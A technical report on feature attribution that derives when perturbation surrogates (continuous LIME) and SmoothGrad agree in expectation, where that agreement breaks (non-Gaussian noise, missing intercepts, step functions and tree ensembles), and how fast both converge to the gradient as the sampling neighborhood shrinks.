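# Convergence of perturbation surrogates and gradient explanations as the sampling neighborhood shrinks

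## Gradients, local linear surrogates and neighborhoods

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, which the user reads as how much that feature mattered. For a credit model that predicts the probability of default from income, debts and age, an attribution for one applicant might put a large positive weight on debts, a smaller negative weight on income and almost none on age. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from two things that people tend to confuse with it. Explanation is the wider category, which also includes rules, similar past cases and counterfactuals. Causal analysis concerns what would happen if someone intervened to change a feature. Gradient-based attributions, like most others, cannot be read causally without further assumptions about how the data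 arose.

Let f be the model, reduced to one numerical output such as a price or the probability of one class, and let x be the input, with d features. There are two common ways to get d weights out of f and x. One is to differentiate f at x, which requires access to the model's internals and describes f at that point. The other is to query f at many randomly altered copies of x and fit a linear model, the surrogate, to the outputs. This requires only the outputs and describes f over a region. If f is smooth, it is nearly linear close to x, so the surrogate's slope should approach the gradient as the region shrinks. Whether it does, and how fast, depends on details of the methods that are easy to overlook.

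### The gradient and how it changes

The gradient of f at x is the vector of its d partial derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which f changes with one feature while the others are held fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated its use as an explanation with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where the sizes of the weights w rank the features. An image-recognition network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function whose slopes are the entries of the gradient. So the gradient already gives a linear surrogate, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the network, with no fitting to samples.

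The slope of f(x) = x³ is its first derivative, 3x², which equals 3 at x = 1. The second derivative, 6x, measures curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope rises from 2.43 at x = 0.9 to 3.63 at x = 1.1. The third derivative, which is 6 everywhere, measures how fast the curvature changes. Because it is not zero, the slope at 0.9 is 0.57 below 3 while the slope at 1.1 is 0.63 above it, so the two average 3.03. On a parabola, whose third derivative is zero, the slopes at these two points would average exactly to the slope at x = 1.

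A straight line through the curve's heights at the same two points, 0.729 and 1.331, has a slope of 3.01. The three candidates for the curve's steepness at x = 1 are now 3 (the gradient), 3.01 (a line fitted to outputs) and 3.03 (an average of nearby gradients). With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the fitted line gives 3.0001 and the averaged gradient gives 3.0003.

With d features, the second derivatives form a d-by-d matrix, the Hessian H. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the partial derivative for feature i changes as feature j changes. The diagonal entries measure curvature along single features, and the other entries measure interactions between pairs of features. For f = x₁x₂, the gradient's weight on x₁ is the value of x₂, so changing x₂ changes the explanation for x₁. A linear model has a Hessian of zeros and the same gradient everywhere.

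### LIME and its continuous version

The best-known perturbation surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier. LIME first represents the input as a string of ones, with one for each word of a text or each patch of similar adjoining pixels in an image. It then switches random subsets of the ones to zero, which deletes those words or grays out those patches, and queries f at each altered input. Each sample gets a weight that falls off exponentially with its squared distance from the original. LIME then uses these weights to fit a sparse linear model that predicts f's outputs from the ones and zeros. A penalized regression picks K features, and least squares sets their coefficients, which are the explanation.

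Tabular LIME samples new feature values, since it cannot delete words as LIME does for text. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default algorithm. It divides each feature's range into bins, usually four, at the quartiles of the training data. For each sample, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from a Gaussian truncated to that bin. The linear model receives only a one for each feature whose value is in the same bin as x, and a zero otherwise. A coefficient therefore measures the effect on f of, for example, feature 3 lying between 1.5 and 7.8 rather than outside that range, not the slope of f.

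Binning in LIME is optional. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) turned it off in an experiment on the effects of discretizing a feature, because LIME would otherwise have binned that feature in the control condition too. Without binning, a coefficient is a local slope per training standard deviation of the feature, so dividing it by that standard deviation gives it the units of a partial derivative.

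Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, went further and stripped LIME down to a version they call Continuous LIME, or C-LIME. It draws a₁, …, aₙ from a Gaussian centered at x with standard deviation σ in every direction, queries f at each, and picks the intercept b and slopes w that minimize

(1/n) Σ (f(aᵢ) − b − w·aᵢ)².

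The slopes w are the explanation. The table sets C-LIME beside the defaults that the documentation of the LIME library gives for tabular data.

| | LIME, tabular defaults | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the linear fit | same-bin indicators, 0 or 1 | the feature values themselves |
| Where samples come from | random bins across the training range | a Gaussian centered at x |
| Sample weights | exponential kernel | all equal |
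| Penalty on coefficients | ridge, which shrinks them toward zero | none |
| Features in the result | at most 10 | all d |

The general LIME framework also allows nonlinear surrogates, such as decision trees, but C-LIME does not. Agarwal and colleagues justify omitting the kernel by arguing that Gaussian samples already tend to lie close to x. This is less true with many features. In 100 dimensions, a typical sample lies about 10σ from x, and almost none lie much nearer. C-LIME also assumes continuous features, so theorems about it do not automatically apply to LIME as most people use it, with words, patches or bins.

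### SmoothGrad

A map of the raw gradient over an image often looks like static, with scattered pixels lit up for no apparent reason. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the derivatives were fluctuating sharply at very small scales. They plotted the derivatives of the class score with respect to a single pixel along a straight line from an image to a slightly noisier copy that looked identical to a person. The derivatives varied widely, although the network classified every image along the line correctly. Many image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and set negative ones to zero. The output of such a network has kinks, and nothing in ordinary training makes its slope vary smoothly.

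If the slope at x differs that much from the slope a hair's breadth away, an average over the vicinity may be worth more than the value at the point. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to x, computes the gradient there, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

(1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with σ at 10 to 20 percent of the range of the input values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because there was no ground truth, and they conjectured that fluctuating derivatives cause the visual noise. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the method is still meaningful, because with many samples it computes the expected gradient over the neighborhood, which this report calls the smoothed gradient.

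SmoothGrad uses only the derivatives of f and C-LIME uses only its values.

### Scale, width and sample count

These methods have three settings that discussions of a "small neighborhood" often conflate. The perturbation scale σ is the standard deviation of the perturbations around x, so it sets how far from x the samples lie. The kernel width ν, used only in weighted fits, is the distance over which the weights fall off. The number of samples n determines how closely a computed explanation matches the one that infinitely many samples would give, and it doesn't affect the size of the neighborhood.

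Inconsistent notation in the literature adds to the confusion. Smilkov and colleagues use σ for the noise scale, as here, but Ribeiro and colleagues use it for the kernel width. Their kernel is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x. Garreau and von Luxburg call the width ν and put a 2 in the denominator, so for the same width value, the kernel of Ribeiro and colleagues is narrower by a factor of √2. The letter s denotes the sampling width of a weighted surrogate, which is the spread of its samples before weighting.

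Sampling scale and kernel width are not interchangeable. If we draw 5,000 samples of a single feature around x with s = 1 and weight them with a kernel of width ν = 0.1, only about 790 lie within two kernel widths of x, and the rest have little effect on the fit. If we instead draw the samples with σ = 0.1 and use no kernel, about 4,770 lie within the same distance. Both fits concentrate on the same stretch of the curve, but the narrow kernel gives most samples little weight, and the fraction that still matters shrinks quickly as the number of features grows.

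The LIME library takes the number of samples and the kernel width as separate arguments. The defaults are 5,000 samples and a width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 2.6 for a table with 12 features. With binning off, the library draws samples from a Gaussian centered on the mean of the training data rather than on the input x, unless the user sets an option to center it on x.

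The expected explanation is a fixed vector, averaged over the whole Gaussian. An explanation computed from n draws is random, and its difference from the expected explanation is the sampling error. On the curve x³ at x = 1 with σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad has an expected value of 3.03. This differs from the true gradient by 0.03, a smoothing bias that remains however many samples are drawn. With 50 samples, the estimate typically differs from 3.03 by about 0.085, nearly three times the bias. With 5,000 samples, the typical error falls to about 0.0085. So when an experiment uses few samples, noise could easily look like a real difference between two methods, or hide one.

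Patel used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions for 120 people in a census dataset, with 5,000 perturbations each, before and after coarsening the age column in six ways. For four of the six, LIME's weight on age changed no more than it did when Patel reran LIME on unchanged data with a new random seed.

### Methods that disagree and methods that cannot

Sampling noise does not account for all the conflict between explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on several models, including a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features and a risk score. For the methods that depend on sampling, they raised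 the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing appreciably. On the COMPAS network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods still had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, which means that the two methods tended to order the seven features in opposite ways. *GRANITE* (2026) relates such disagreement to how methods treat feature interactions and correlations in the data.

The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly throughout Krishna and colleagues' tests on tabular data, so some pairs of methods evidently agree for a reason. Nearly all the interviewees also held that the raw importance values of different methods are not comparable. They are right about most pairs. For example, a Shapley value is a feature's share of a prediction, so it can't be compared with a slope. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME are an exception because all three return a change in f per unit of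 each feature, so we can subtract one from another to measure how much they differ.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) gave the first theoretical analysis of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. They showed that when f is linear, the expected coefficients of tabular LIME are proportional to the partial derivatives. The constant of proportionality depends on the bins and the kernel width, and some choices of these make an important feature vanish from the explanation. They also noted that binning hides the link with the gradient. Agarwal and colleagues removed the bins and proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected output when both use the same Gaussian.

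Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, then described eight methods as a single procedure that fits a linear model to f over some neighborhood by minimizing some loss. In C-LIME the loss is the squared difference between the outputs of f and the linear model. In SmoothGrad it is the squared difference between their gradients, over the same Gaussian neighborhood. The plain gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as σ goes to zero. Versions of LIME with a kernel need separate treatment, because the limit as the kernel narrows depends on which inputs the fit uses. Han and colleagues also proved that if no linear function matches the model, an explanation that is accurate in one neighborhood is badly wrong in some other neighborhood. They conclude that a prediction has no best explanation until somebody specifies the neighborhood.

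## Why continuous LIME and SmoothGrad agree in expectation

The equality of C-LIME and SmoothGrad in expectation is Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues. It concerns a Gaussian centered at x with any invertible covariance matrix Σ. The usual choice, independent noise with standard deviation σ on every feature, is the case Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. If a is a random draw from this Gaussian, then

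expected SmoothGrad = expected C-LIME = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

Entry i of the vector cov(a, f(a)) is the covariance between feature i of the perturbed input and the model's output. If the noise is independent across features with variance σ², multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry by σ², so the weight on feature i is cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ². If the noise is correlated, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ also removes the effect of the correlations between features. For example, suppose f returns x₁, and the noise on x₁ and x₂ has variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The covariances with the output are then 1 and 0.5, because x₂ tends to move with x₁. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns them into 1 and 0, the correct slopes.

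We can check the theorem by hand on the curve x³ at x = 1. Let a = 1 + z, where z is the Gaussian noise, so that a³ = 1 + 3z + 3z² + z³. The averages of z², z³ and z⁴ are σ², 0 and 3σ⁴, so the covariance of z with a³ is 3σ² + 3σ⁴. Dividing by σ² gives a slope of 3 + 3σ², which is 3.03 at σ = 0.1, the same as SmoothGrad's expected value there. The line through the curve's heights at 0.9 and 1.1 had a slope of only 3.01 because it used two fixed points instead of Gaussian noise.

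The proof first uses least-squares algebra to derive the covariance formula, which holds for any noise with mean zero. It then uses Stein's lemma, which applies only to Gaussian noise, to convert the covariance into an average gradient.

### Least squares gives a covariance

With infinitely many samples, C-LIME's b and w minimize E[(f(a) − b − w·a)²], where E is the average over the noise. We can write a = x + z, where z has mean zero and covariance Σ. The surrogate b + w·a is then c + w·z, where c = b + w·x. Since b can take any value, so can c, and we can minimize over c and w instead.

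At the minimum, the derivative with respect to c is zero, which gives c = E[f(a)]. The derivative with respect to w is zero too, which gives

E[z f(a)] − c E[z] − E[zzᵀ] w = 0.

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero, and E[zzᵀ] is Σ. So Σw = E[z f(a)], and because z has mean zero, the right-hand side is exactly cov(a, f(a)). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives C-LIME's half of the theorem. (A ridge penalty of strength λ would put (Σ + λI)⁻¹ in place of Σ⁻¹ and break the match.)

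This argument requires neither Gaussian noise nor a smooth f. In *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, Luo, Barut and Jin derived the same formula for a surrogate that must equal the model's output at x. This constraint doesn't change the expected slope, because subtracting the constant f(x) from every output doesn't change the covariance with z. They observed that with independent Gaussian noise their estimate behaves much like SmoothGrad, and that the two are identical if f is linear in the neighborhood. Combining their formula with Stein's lemma shows that the two have the same expected value for every f that meets the lemma's conditions, even if f is nonlinear there.

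### Stein's lemma turns the covariance into an average gradient

Charles Stein published the lemma in 1981, in a paper on estimating the mean of a Gaussian. In one dimension, for Gaussian noise z with mean zero and standard deviation σ and a function g without jumps,

E[z g(z)] = σ² E[g′(z)].

The proof rests on a peculiarity of the Gaussian density p(z) = exp(−z²/2σ²)/(σ√2π). Its derivative is p′(z) = −(z/σ²) p(z), so we can replace z p(z) with −σ² p′(z) and integrate by parts:

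E[z g(z)] = ∫ z g(z) p(z) dz = −σ² ∫ g(z) p′(z) dz = −σ² [g(z) p(z)] + σ² ∫ g′(z) p(z) dz.

The square bracket is the difference between the values of g(z)p(z) at plus and minus infinity. It vanishes because the density falls off faster than any ordinary g grows, which leaves σ² E[g′(z)]. The identity can fail only if g grows extremely fast. For example, when g(z) = exp(z²), neither side exists once σ reaches about 0.71.

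With several features and independent noise, we hold every feature but the i-th fixed, apply the one-dimensional lemma along feature i, and then average over the others. The result is E[zᵢ f(x + z)] = σ² E[∂f/∂xᵢ], with the derivative taken at x + z. For correlated noise, write z = Lu, where u has independent standard Gaussian entries and LLᵀ = Σ. By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to u is Lᵀ∇f, so the independent case gives E[u f(x + z)] = Lᵀ E[∇f(x + z)]. Multiplying by L gives

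cov(a, f(a)) = Σ E[∇f(a)],

and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ completes the proof.

A more intuitive explanation uses F(x) = E[f(x + z)], a blurred copy of f whose value at x is the average output over the neighborhood. We can find the slope of F by moving x slightly, carrying all the sample points along, and averaging the resulting changes in f. SmoothGrad does this, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives it as the standard way to estimate the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed function. We can also find the slope from the outputs of f alone, by keeping the points fixed and sliding the bell curve that weights them, so that points on one side count for more and points on the other side count for less.

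*Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) uses the second calculation for general noise distributions. The weight on the output at x + z is minus the slope of the noise density at z. For a Gaussian, this weight is z p(z)/σ², which is the density p(z) times a multiple of the displacement z. Least squares also weights each sampled output by its displacement, so C-LIME computes the gradient of the blurred function F.

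### Agreement at every scale

SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation at every σ, because the proof doesn't assume that σ is small. For example, take f(t) = t³ at t = 0, where the gradient is 0, and let z ~ N(0, σ²). SmoothGrad's expected value is E[3z²] = 3σ², and C-LIME's is E[z · z³]/σ² = 3σ⁴/σ² = 3σ². Both give 0.03 at σ = 0.1 and 300 at σ = 10.

Both methods approach the gradient as σ shrinks because a smooth f is nearly linear close to x. But local linearity can't explain why they match at σ = 10, where no straight line resembles the cubic. Because C-LIME and SmoothGrad are equal in expectation at every σ, their agreement is not evidence that either is close to the gradient. For example, both give 3 on this cubic at σ = 1, which confirms the theorem but provides no information about the slope at 0.

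A somewhat more flexible surrogate does not necessarily help either. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2024) examines what economists' regressions recover when the true relationship is nonlinear. It shows that if the input is Gaussian and the fit includes a squared term, the slope of the fitted parabola at the Gaussian's center is still the average gradient, as it is for a straight line. For the cubic at 0, C-LIME with squares would therefore still give 3σ². Adding a cubic term would bring this down to 0, but only because f is a cubic.

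### Noise that is not Gaussian

If the noise is uniform on the interval from −δ to δ instead of Gaussian, the surrogate slope and the averaged gradient differ for f(t) = t³ at 0. The averages of z² and z⁴ are δ²/3 and δ⁴/5, so the averaged gradient is E[3z²] = δ² and the surrogate slope is E[z⁴]/E[z²] = 0.6δ². The slope is 40 percent smaller than the averaged gradient for every δ, although both tend to the true gradient of 0 as δ shrinks.

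The surrogate still averages the gradients of f over the interval, only not evenly. For one feature, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller showed that a least-squares slope is always a weighted average of derivatives, a result they trace to the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki in 1996. The weight on the derivative at displacement t is

ω(t) = cov(1{z ≥ t}, z)/var(z),

where 1{z ≥ t} equals 1 if the noise is at least t and 0 otherwise. These weights are never negative and add up to one. They peak at the mean of the noise and fall to zero at its extremes, and they depend only on the noise, not on f. For Gaussian noise, ω is the Gaussian density itself, which is Stein's lemma again.

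For uniform noise the formula gives a parabola, ω(t) = 3(δ² − t²)/(4δ³). At the center this is one and a half times the even weight of 1/(2δ) that the averaged gradient uses, and at ±δ it is zero. The weight is largest at the center because a steep stretch of f there lifts half of the samples above the other half, which tilts the fitted line a lot, while a steep stretch near the edge lifts only the few samples beyond it and tilts the line less. The cubic is flat in the middle and steep at the edges, so the parabola gives more weight to the flat part and the surrogate's slope comes out lower than the averaged gradient. Weighting 3t² by the parabola and integrating gives 0.6δ², which matches the slope of the fitted line.

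The same formula explains the earlier fitted slope of 3.01. If the noise is always either −0.1 or 0.1, the weights are equal across the interval between them, so the fitted slope is the average slope of x³ from 0.9 to 1.1. The averaged gradient is 3.03 because it uses only the slopes at 0.9 and 1.1.

For the cubic at 0, any noise z with mean zero and standard deviation σ gives an averaged gradient of 3σ². The surrogate's slope is E[z⁴]/σ², which depends on how heavy the tails of the noise are.

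| Noise with standard deviation σ | Surrogate slope for t³ at 0 | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Two values, −σ and σ | σ² | 3σ² |
| Uniform | 1.8σ² | 3σ² |
| Gaussian | 3σ² | 3σ² |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | 6σ² | 3σ² |

Other distributions can match the Gaussian on a cubic, since this requires only the right average of z⁴, but none matches it on every smooth function. Equality for every f requires the weights ω to equal the noise density. This forces p′(z) = −(z/σ²) p(z), which only the Gaussian density solves. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014), a statistics paper that builds on Stein's lemma, also notes that the converse of the lemma is true.

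With several features, non-Gaussian noise can cause a worse problem than uneven weights. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) extends Yitzhaki's result to regressions with several inputs. The slope for one feature is still a weighted average of the partial derivatives for that feature, provided that the feature's expected value given the others is a linear function of them. Uniform noise drawn independently for each feature meets this condition, and so does Gaussian noise, correlated or not. When the condition fails, the slope includes an extra term that can come entirely from the other features.

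For example, let the noise on feature 1 be a standard Gaussian z₁, and let the noise on feature 2 be z₂ = z₁² − 1 + e, where e is independent of z₁ with mean zero and variance 2. The two are uncorrelated, but z₂ depends nonlinearly on z₁. If the model's output is z₁², feature 2 has no effect on it, so the averaged gradient for feature 2 is 0. The surrogate's slope for feature 2, however, is cov(z₂, z₁²)/var(z₂) = 2/4 = 0.5, because a linear surrogate cannot represent z₁² directly and z₂ is correlated with it. The same problem could arise when perturbations are drawn from real data instead of Gaussian noise, perhaps to make the altered inputs look realistic, because real features often depend on one another nonlinearly.

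### One covariance for both methods

C-LIME and SmoothGrad average the gradient over different neighborhoods if their sampling covariances, Σ₁ and Σ₂, differ. On the cubic at 0, C-LIME with σ = 0.1 gives 0.03 and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives 0.12. More samples won't close this gap. Standardizing the features for one method and adding equal noise to the raw features for the other can easily create a covariance mismatch accidentally.

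C-LIME and SmoothGrad can give different expected results even when their noise has the same variance for each feature, because correlations between features also matter. For example, the gradient of f = x₁x₂x₃ is zero at the origin. The partial derivative for x₃ is x₁x₂, and its average over the neighborhood is the covariance of the noise on x₁ and x₂. With independent noise of variance 1, C-LIME gives weights of 0, 0 and 0. If SmoothGrad uses noise with the same variances but a correlation of 0.5 between x₁ and x₂, it gives 0, 0 and 0.5.

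To explain image classifiers with fewer queries, Luo and colleagues replaced independent pixel noise with strongly correlated Gaussian noise that contains sharp contrasts, like the boundaries of objects. They pointed out that this also changes what the method estimates. By Theorem 1, the expected slopes of their basic, unpenalized estimate still equal a SmoothGrad explanation, but one that uses the same correlated noise instead of standard SmoothGrad's independent noise.

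### Why the surrogate needs an intercept

Suppose that f returns 10 for every input. Its gradient is zero everywhere, and C-LIME correctly gives slopes of zero and an intercept of 10. Now remove the intercept, so that the surrogate is w·a and must pass through the origin. At x = (3, 4), the only way for it to get near 10 is to tilt. Minimizing E[(10 − w·a)²] with independent noise gives

w = 10x/(σ² + ‖x‖²),

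where ‖x‖² is the squared length of x, here 25. With σ = 1, the weights are about 1.15 and 1.54, for a model that ignores both features. Shrinking the neighborhood makes things slightly worse: at σ = 0.1 they are about 1.20 and 1.60.

For a single feature and a general f, the slope through the origin is

w = (σ² m + x F)/(σ² + x²),

where m is the average gradient and F the average output over the neighborhood. As σ goes to zero, w tends to f(x)/x when x is not 0. This is the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve, and it generally has nothing to do with how steep the curve is there.

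The literature is a little careless about the intercept. Agarwal and colleagues leave it out of their notation and say that centering makes this harmless. Their proof of Theorem 1 correctly includes it. But in their proof of the sample-size bound for C-LIME, they write the expected explanation as E[aaᵀ]⁻¹E[a f(a)] without centering a. This is the formula for a fit through the origin, and for the constant function above it gives 1.15 and 1.54 instead of 0 and 0. Han and colleagues also omit the intercept when they list the linear models behind C-LIME and seven other methods as w·x, although they include one when they analyze the gradient-matching loss.

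Centering the input makes a fit without an intercept work. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), a framework that generalizes LIME, recovers SmoothGrad from a squared-error fit with no intercept, using a linear model whose input is the displacement z instead of a. The surrogate w·z is zero at x, but the expected slopes are still correct because a constant has no covariance with z.

Even then, an intercept helps when samples are limited. For the constant function, C-LIME with an intercept gives slopes of exactly zero once there are enough samples to determine the fit. The centered fit without an intercept gives zero only on average. With 1,000 samples and σ = 0.1, its slope on each feature is typically off by about 3, because the constant 10 multiplies random imbalances in the noise. Subtracting f(x) from the outputs first, as Luo and colleagues do, removes the error in this example.

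### Jumps and tree ensembles

Let f be a step, equal to 0 for t < 0 and 1 for t ≥ 0. Its derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. A random draw lands exactly on the jump with probability zero, so SmoothGrad gives 0 for every x and every σ. C-LIME compares outputs on the two sides and does register the step. If the jump lies at a distance b from x, its expected slope is

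E[z · 1{z ≥ b}]/σ² = φ(b/σ)/σ,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. At the jump itself this is about 0.40/σ, or 4.0 when σ = 0.1 and 40 when σ = 0.01. One standard deviation away it is 0.24/σ, and three standard deviations away it is 0.004/σ.

So Theorem 1 is false for this function, though Agarwal and colleagues state it without any condition on f. Their proof uses a version of Stein's lemma that requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere (outside a set of zero volume) and that their average size be finite. The step satisfies both conditions, so they are too weak to guarantee the result. Their experiments couldn't have exposed the problem, because the neural networks used ELU units, which have no jumps.

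*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* gives the condition the lemma needs, which is absolute continuity. A function of one variable is absolutely continuous if integrating its derivative recovers every change in the function. The step fails because its derivative integrates to 0 while the function rises by 1. Continuity alone isn't enough, because the Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 but its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad would give 0 for it too. With several features, f must be continuous, and absolutely continuous along almost every line parallel to an axis.

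The same paper also works out what happens when a function has a finite number of jumps and is absolutely continuous between them. Integration by parts then leaves an extra term at each jump, and for one feature the result is

C-LIME = SmoothGrad + (1/σ) Σₖ φ(bₖ/σ) Jₖ,

where the sum runs over the jumps, bₖ is the distance from x to jump k, and Jₖ is its height, negative if f drops.

The equality still holds when the function has kinks. A ReLU network is continuous and consists of linear pieces, so integrating its slope recovers the function. For a single ReLU at its kink, SmoothGrad averages equal numbers of slopes of 0 and 1 to get 0.5, and C-LIME gets E[z · max(z, 0)]/σ², which is also 0.5 at every σ. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* draws the same contrast between the ReLU and the step function, showing that averaging derivatives gives the correct gradient of the blurred function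 for the ReLU but incorrectly gives 0 for the step.

The same problem arises with second derivatives, because the slope of a ReLU is itself a step. *SmoothHess* (2023), which measures interactions between features in ReLU networks, needed a version of Stein's lemma that turns gradients into second derivatives. That version fails for these networks because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. However, dividing the covariance between the noise and the gradients by the noise covariance still gives the Hessian of the blurred network. C-LIME's slope for a step is meaningful for the same reason, since φ(b/σ)/σ is the slope at x of the smooth ramp that blurring produces from the step.

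Decision trees are the most important models that the theorem leaves out. A tree splits the input space into boxes and returns a constant in each, so its output changes only by jumping at the splits. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees average or sum many such functions, so their outputs are also piecewise constant. SmoothGrad gives a vector of zeros for all of these models at every scale, while C-LIME's weights come entirely from the jumps. Because the covariance formula is linear in f, C-LIME's expected weights for a forest are the average of its expected weights for the individual trees. The theorem also leaves out classifiers that return a hard label instead of a probability, because their outputs are piecewise constant too.

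Suppose a tree with one feature returns 0.2 below 1, 0.5 between 1 and 2, and 0.4 above 2. At x = 1.2 with σ = 0.5, the rise of 0.3 is 0.4 standard deviations away and the drop of 0.1 is 1.6 standard deviations away, so the formula gives C-LIME a slope of about 0.20. With σ = 0.05, the nearest split is four standard deviations away and the slope falls to 0.0008. The two methods converge here as the neighborhood shrinks because x isn't on a split. Their shared limit is 0, even though the feature raises the tree's output from 0.2 to 0.5 at a split only 0.2 from x.

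## The limit as the perturbation scale goes to zero, and its rate

The tree is flat around x = 1.2, so its gradient there is 0, the same as the limit shared by C-LIME and SmoothGrad. For a smooth model with the neighborhood centered at x, the smoothed gradient E[∇f(x + z)] also tends to ∇f(x) as σ goes to zero, provided the gradient is continuous at x and does not grow so fast far away that the average fails to exist.

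Because the gradient is continuous at x, it stays within any small tolerance of ∇f(x), such as 0.01, everywhere inside some radius r. Draws inside this radius therefore shift the average by less than that tolerance. Draws outside it may have very different gradients, but they become rare as σ shrinks. With one feature and r = 0.1, about 4.6 percent of draws fall outside when σ = 0.05, and fewer than one in a million when σ = 0.02. With d features, a typical draw lies about σ√d from x, so with 100 features σ must be below 0.01 for most draws to fall within the same radius.

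### The delta-function argument

Theorem 1 of Han and colleagues reaches this limit through the gradient-matching loss. For n perturbed inputs, the loss is

(1/n) Σ ‖∇f(x + εᵢ) − w‖²,

where w contains the slopes of the linear model. The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so the best w is the SmoothGrad explanation. This holds exactly for the same n draws, not only in expectation. Han and colleagues then let σ go to zero. The Gaussian density narrows into a Dirac delta, an idealized spike with all its mass at one point, and averaging the gradient against a spike at x returns ∇f(x).

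For this last step they assume that the gradient has compact support, meaning it is zero outside some bounded region. This is much stricter than necessary and rules out every linear model with a nonzero weight, including the linear regression in their experiments. The assumption also isn't sufficient, because SmoothGrad converges to the gradient at x only if the gradient is continuous there. For example, the gradient of a triangular bump has compact support, but at the foot of the bump, where the function has no gradient, SmoothGrad tends to half the slope of the side. The theorem's conclusion still holds for smooth models under the weaker conditions above.

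### The surrogate's limit

Agarwal and colleagues showed that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected value at every σ, so for a smooth f, C-LIME's expected slopes also tend to the gradient as σ goes to zero.

The covariance formula gives a more general result because it doesn't require the two methods to agree. With f(x) subtracted from the outputs, C-LIME's expected slopes are E[z (f(x + z) − f(x))]/σ². If f is differentiable at x, then f(x + z) − f(x) equals ∇f(x)·z plus a remainder that shrinks faster than the length of z. The first term contributes ∇f(x), since E[zzᵀ] = σ²I, and the remainder's contribution vanishes as σ goes to zero if the outputs don't grow too fast. C-LIME's expected slopes therefore converge to the gradient under only these two conditions, which a tree meets at any x that isn't on a split.

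Nesterov (2011) wrote the limit in a similar form in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*. As σ goes to zero, the gradient of the blurred function tends to E[u f′(x, u)], where u is a standard Gaussian vector and f′(x, u) is the directional derivative of f at x along u. If f is differentiable at x, this derivative is ∇f(x)·u and the expectation is ∇f(x).

### How fast the bias shrinks

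To judge whether σ = 0.1 is small enough, we need a bound on the smoothing bias as well as the limit. The bound depends on how smooth f is.

Suppose first that the gradient is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by a distance δ changes the gradient by at most Lδ. Then

‖E[∇f(x + z)] − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ E‖∇f(x + z) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ L E‖z‖ ≤ Lσ√d.

The last step holds because the average squared length of z is dσ², and the average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. *ZOAF* (2026), a paper on designing analog circuits, gives the same proof.

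Without further assumptions we can't do much better. Let f be the sum of (L/2) tᵢ|tᵢ| over the features, so that along each feature it is a parabola with its left half flipped. Each partial derivative is L|tᵢ|, which is zero at the origin but averages about 0.80Lσ over the neighborhood. The bias therefore has length about 0.80Lσ√d, and halving σ only halves it.

Now suppose that the Hessian is M-Lipschitz: moving the input by δ changes H by at most Mδ, where the size of a matrix is the most that it can stretch a vector of length one. The function above violates this, because its curvature jumps from −L to L at zero. A Taylor expansion of the gradient gives

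∇f(x + z) = ∇f(x) + Hz + R, with ‖R‖ ≤ (M/2)‖z‖².

Integrating the change in H along the path from x to x + z gives the bound on R. The term Hz is usually the largest part of the difference between the two gradients, but it averages to zero because the noise is centered. The bias therefore comes only from R and is at most Mσ²d/2, so halving σ divides this bound by four.

With a third continuous derivative we can find the main part of R exactly. The second-order part of the i-th partial derivative is ½ Σ (∂³f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ∂xᵢ) zⱼzₖ, summed over all j and k. With independent noise, the average of zⱼzₖ is σ² when j = k and 0 otherwise, so

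smoothed gradient = ∇f(x) + (σ²/2) ∇(Δf)(x) + terms smaller than σ².

Here Δf is the Laplacian of f, the sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian H. For the cubic t³, the Laplacian is 6t and its slope is 6, which gives the bias of 3σ² found earlier. For correlated noise, the same derivation gives the sum of the diagonal entries of ΣH in place of σ²Δf.

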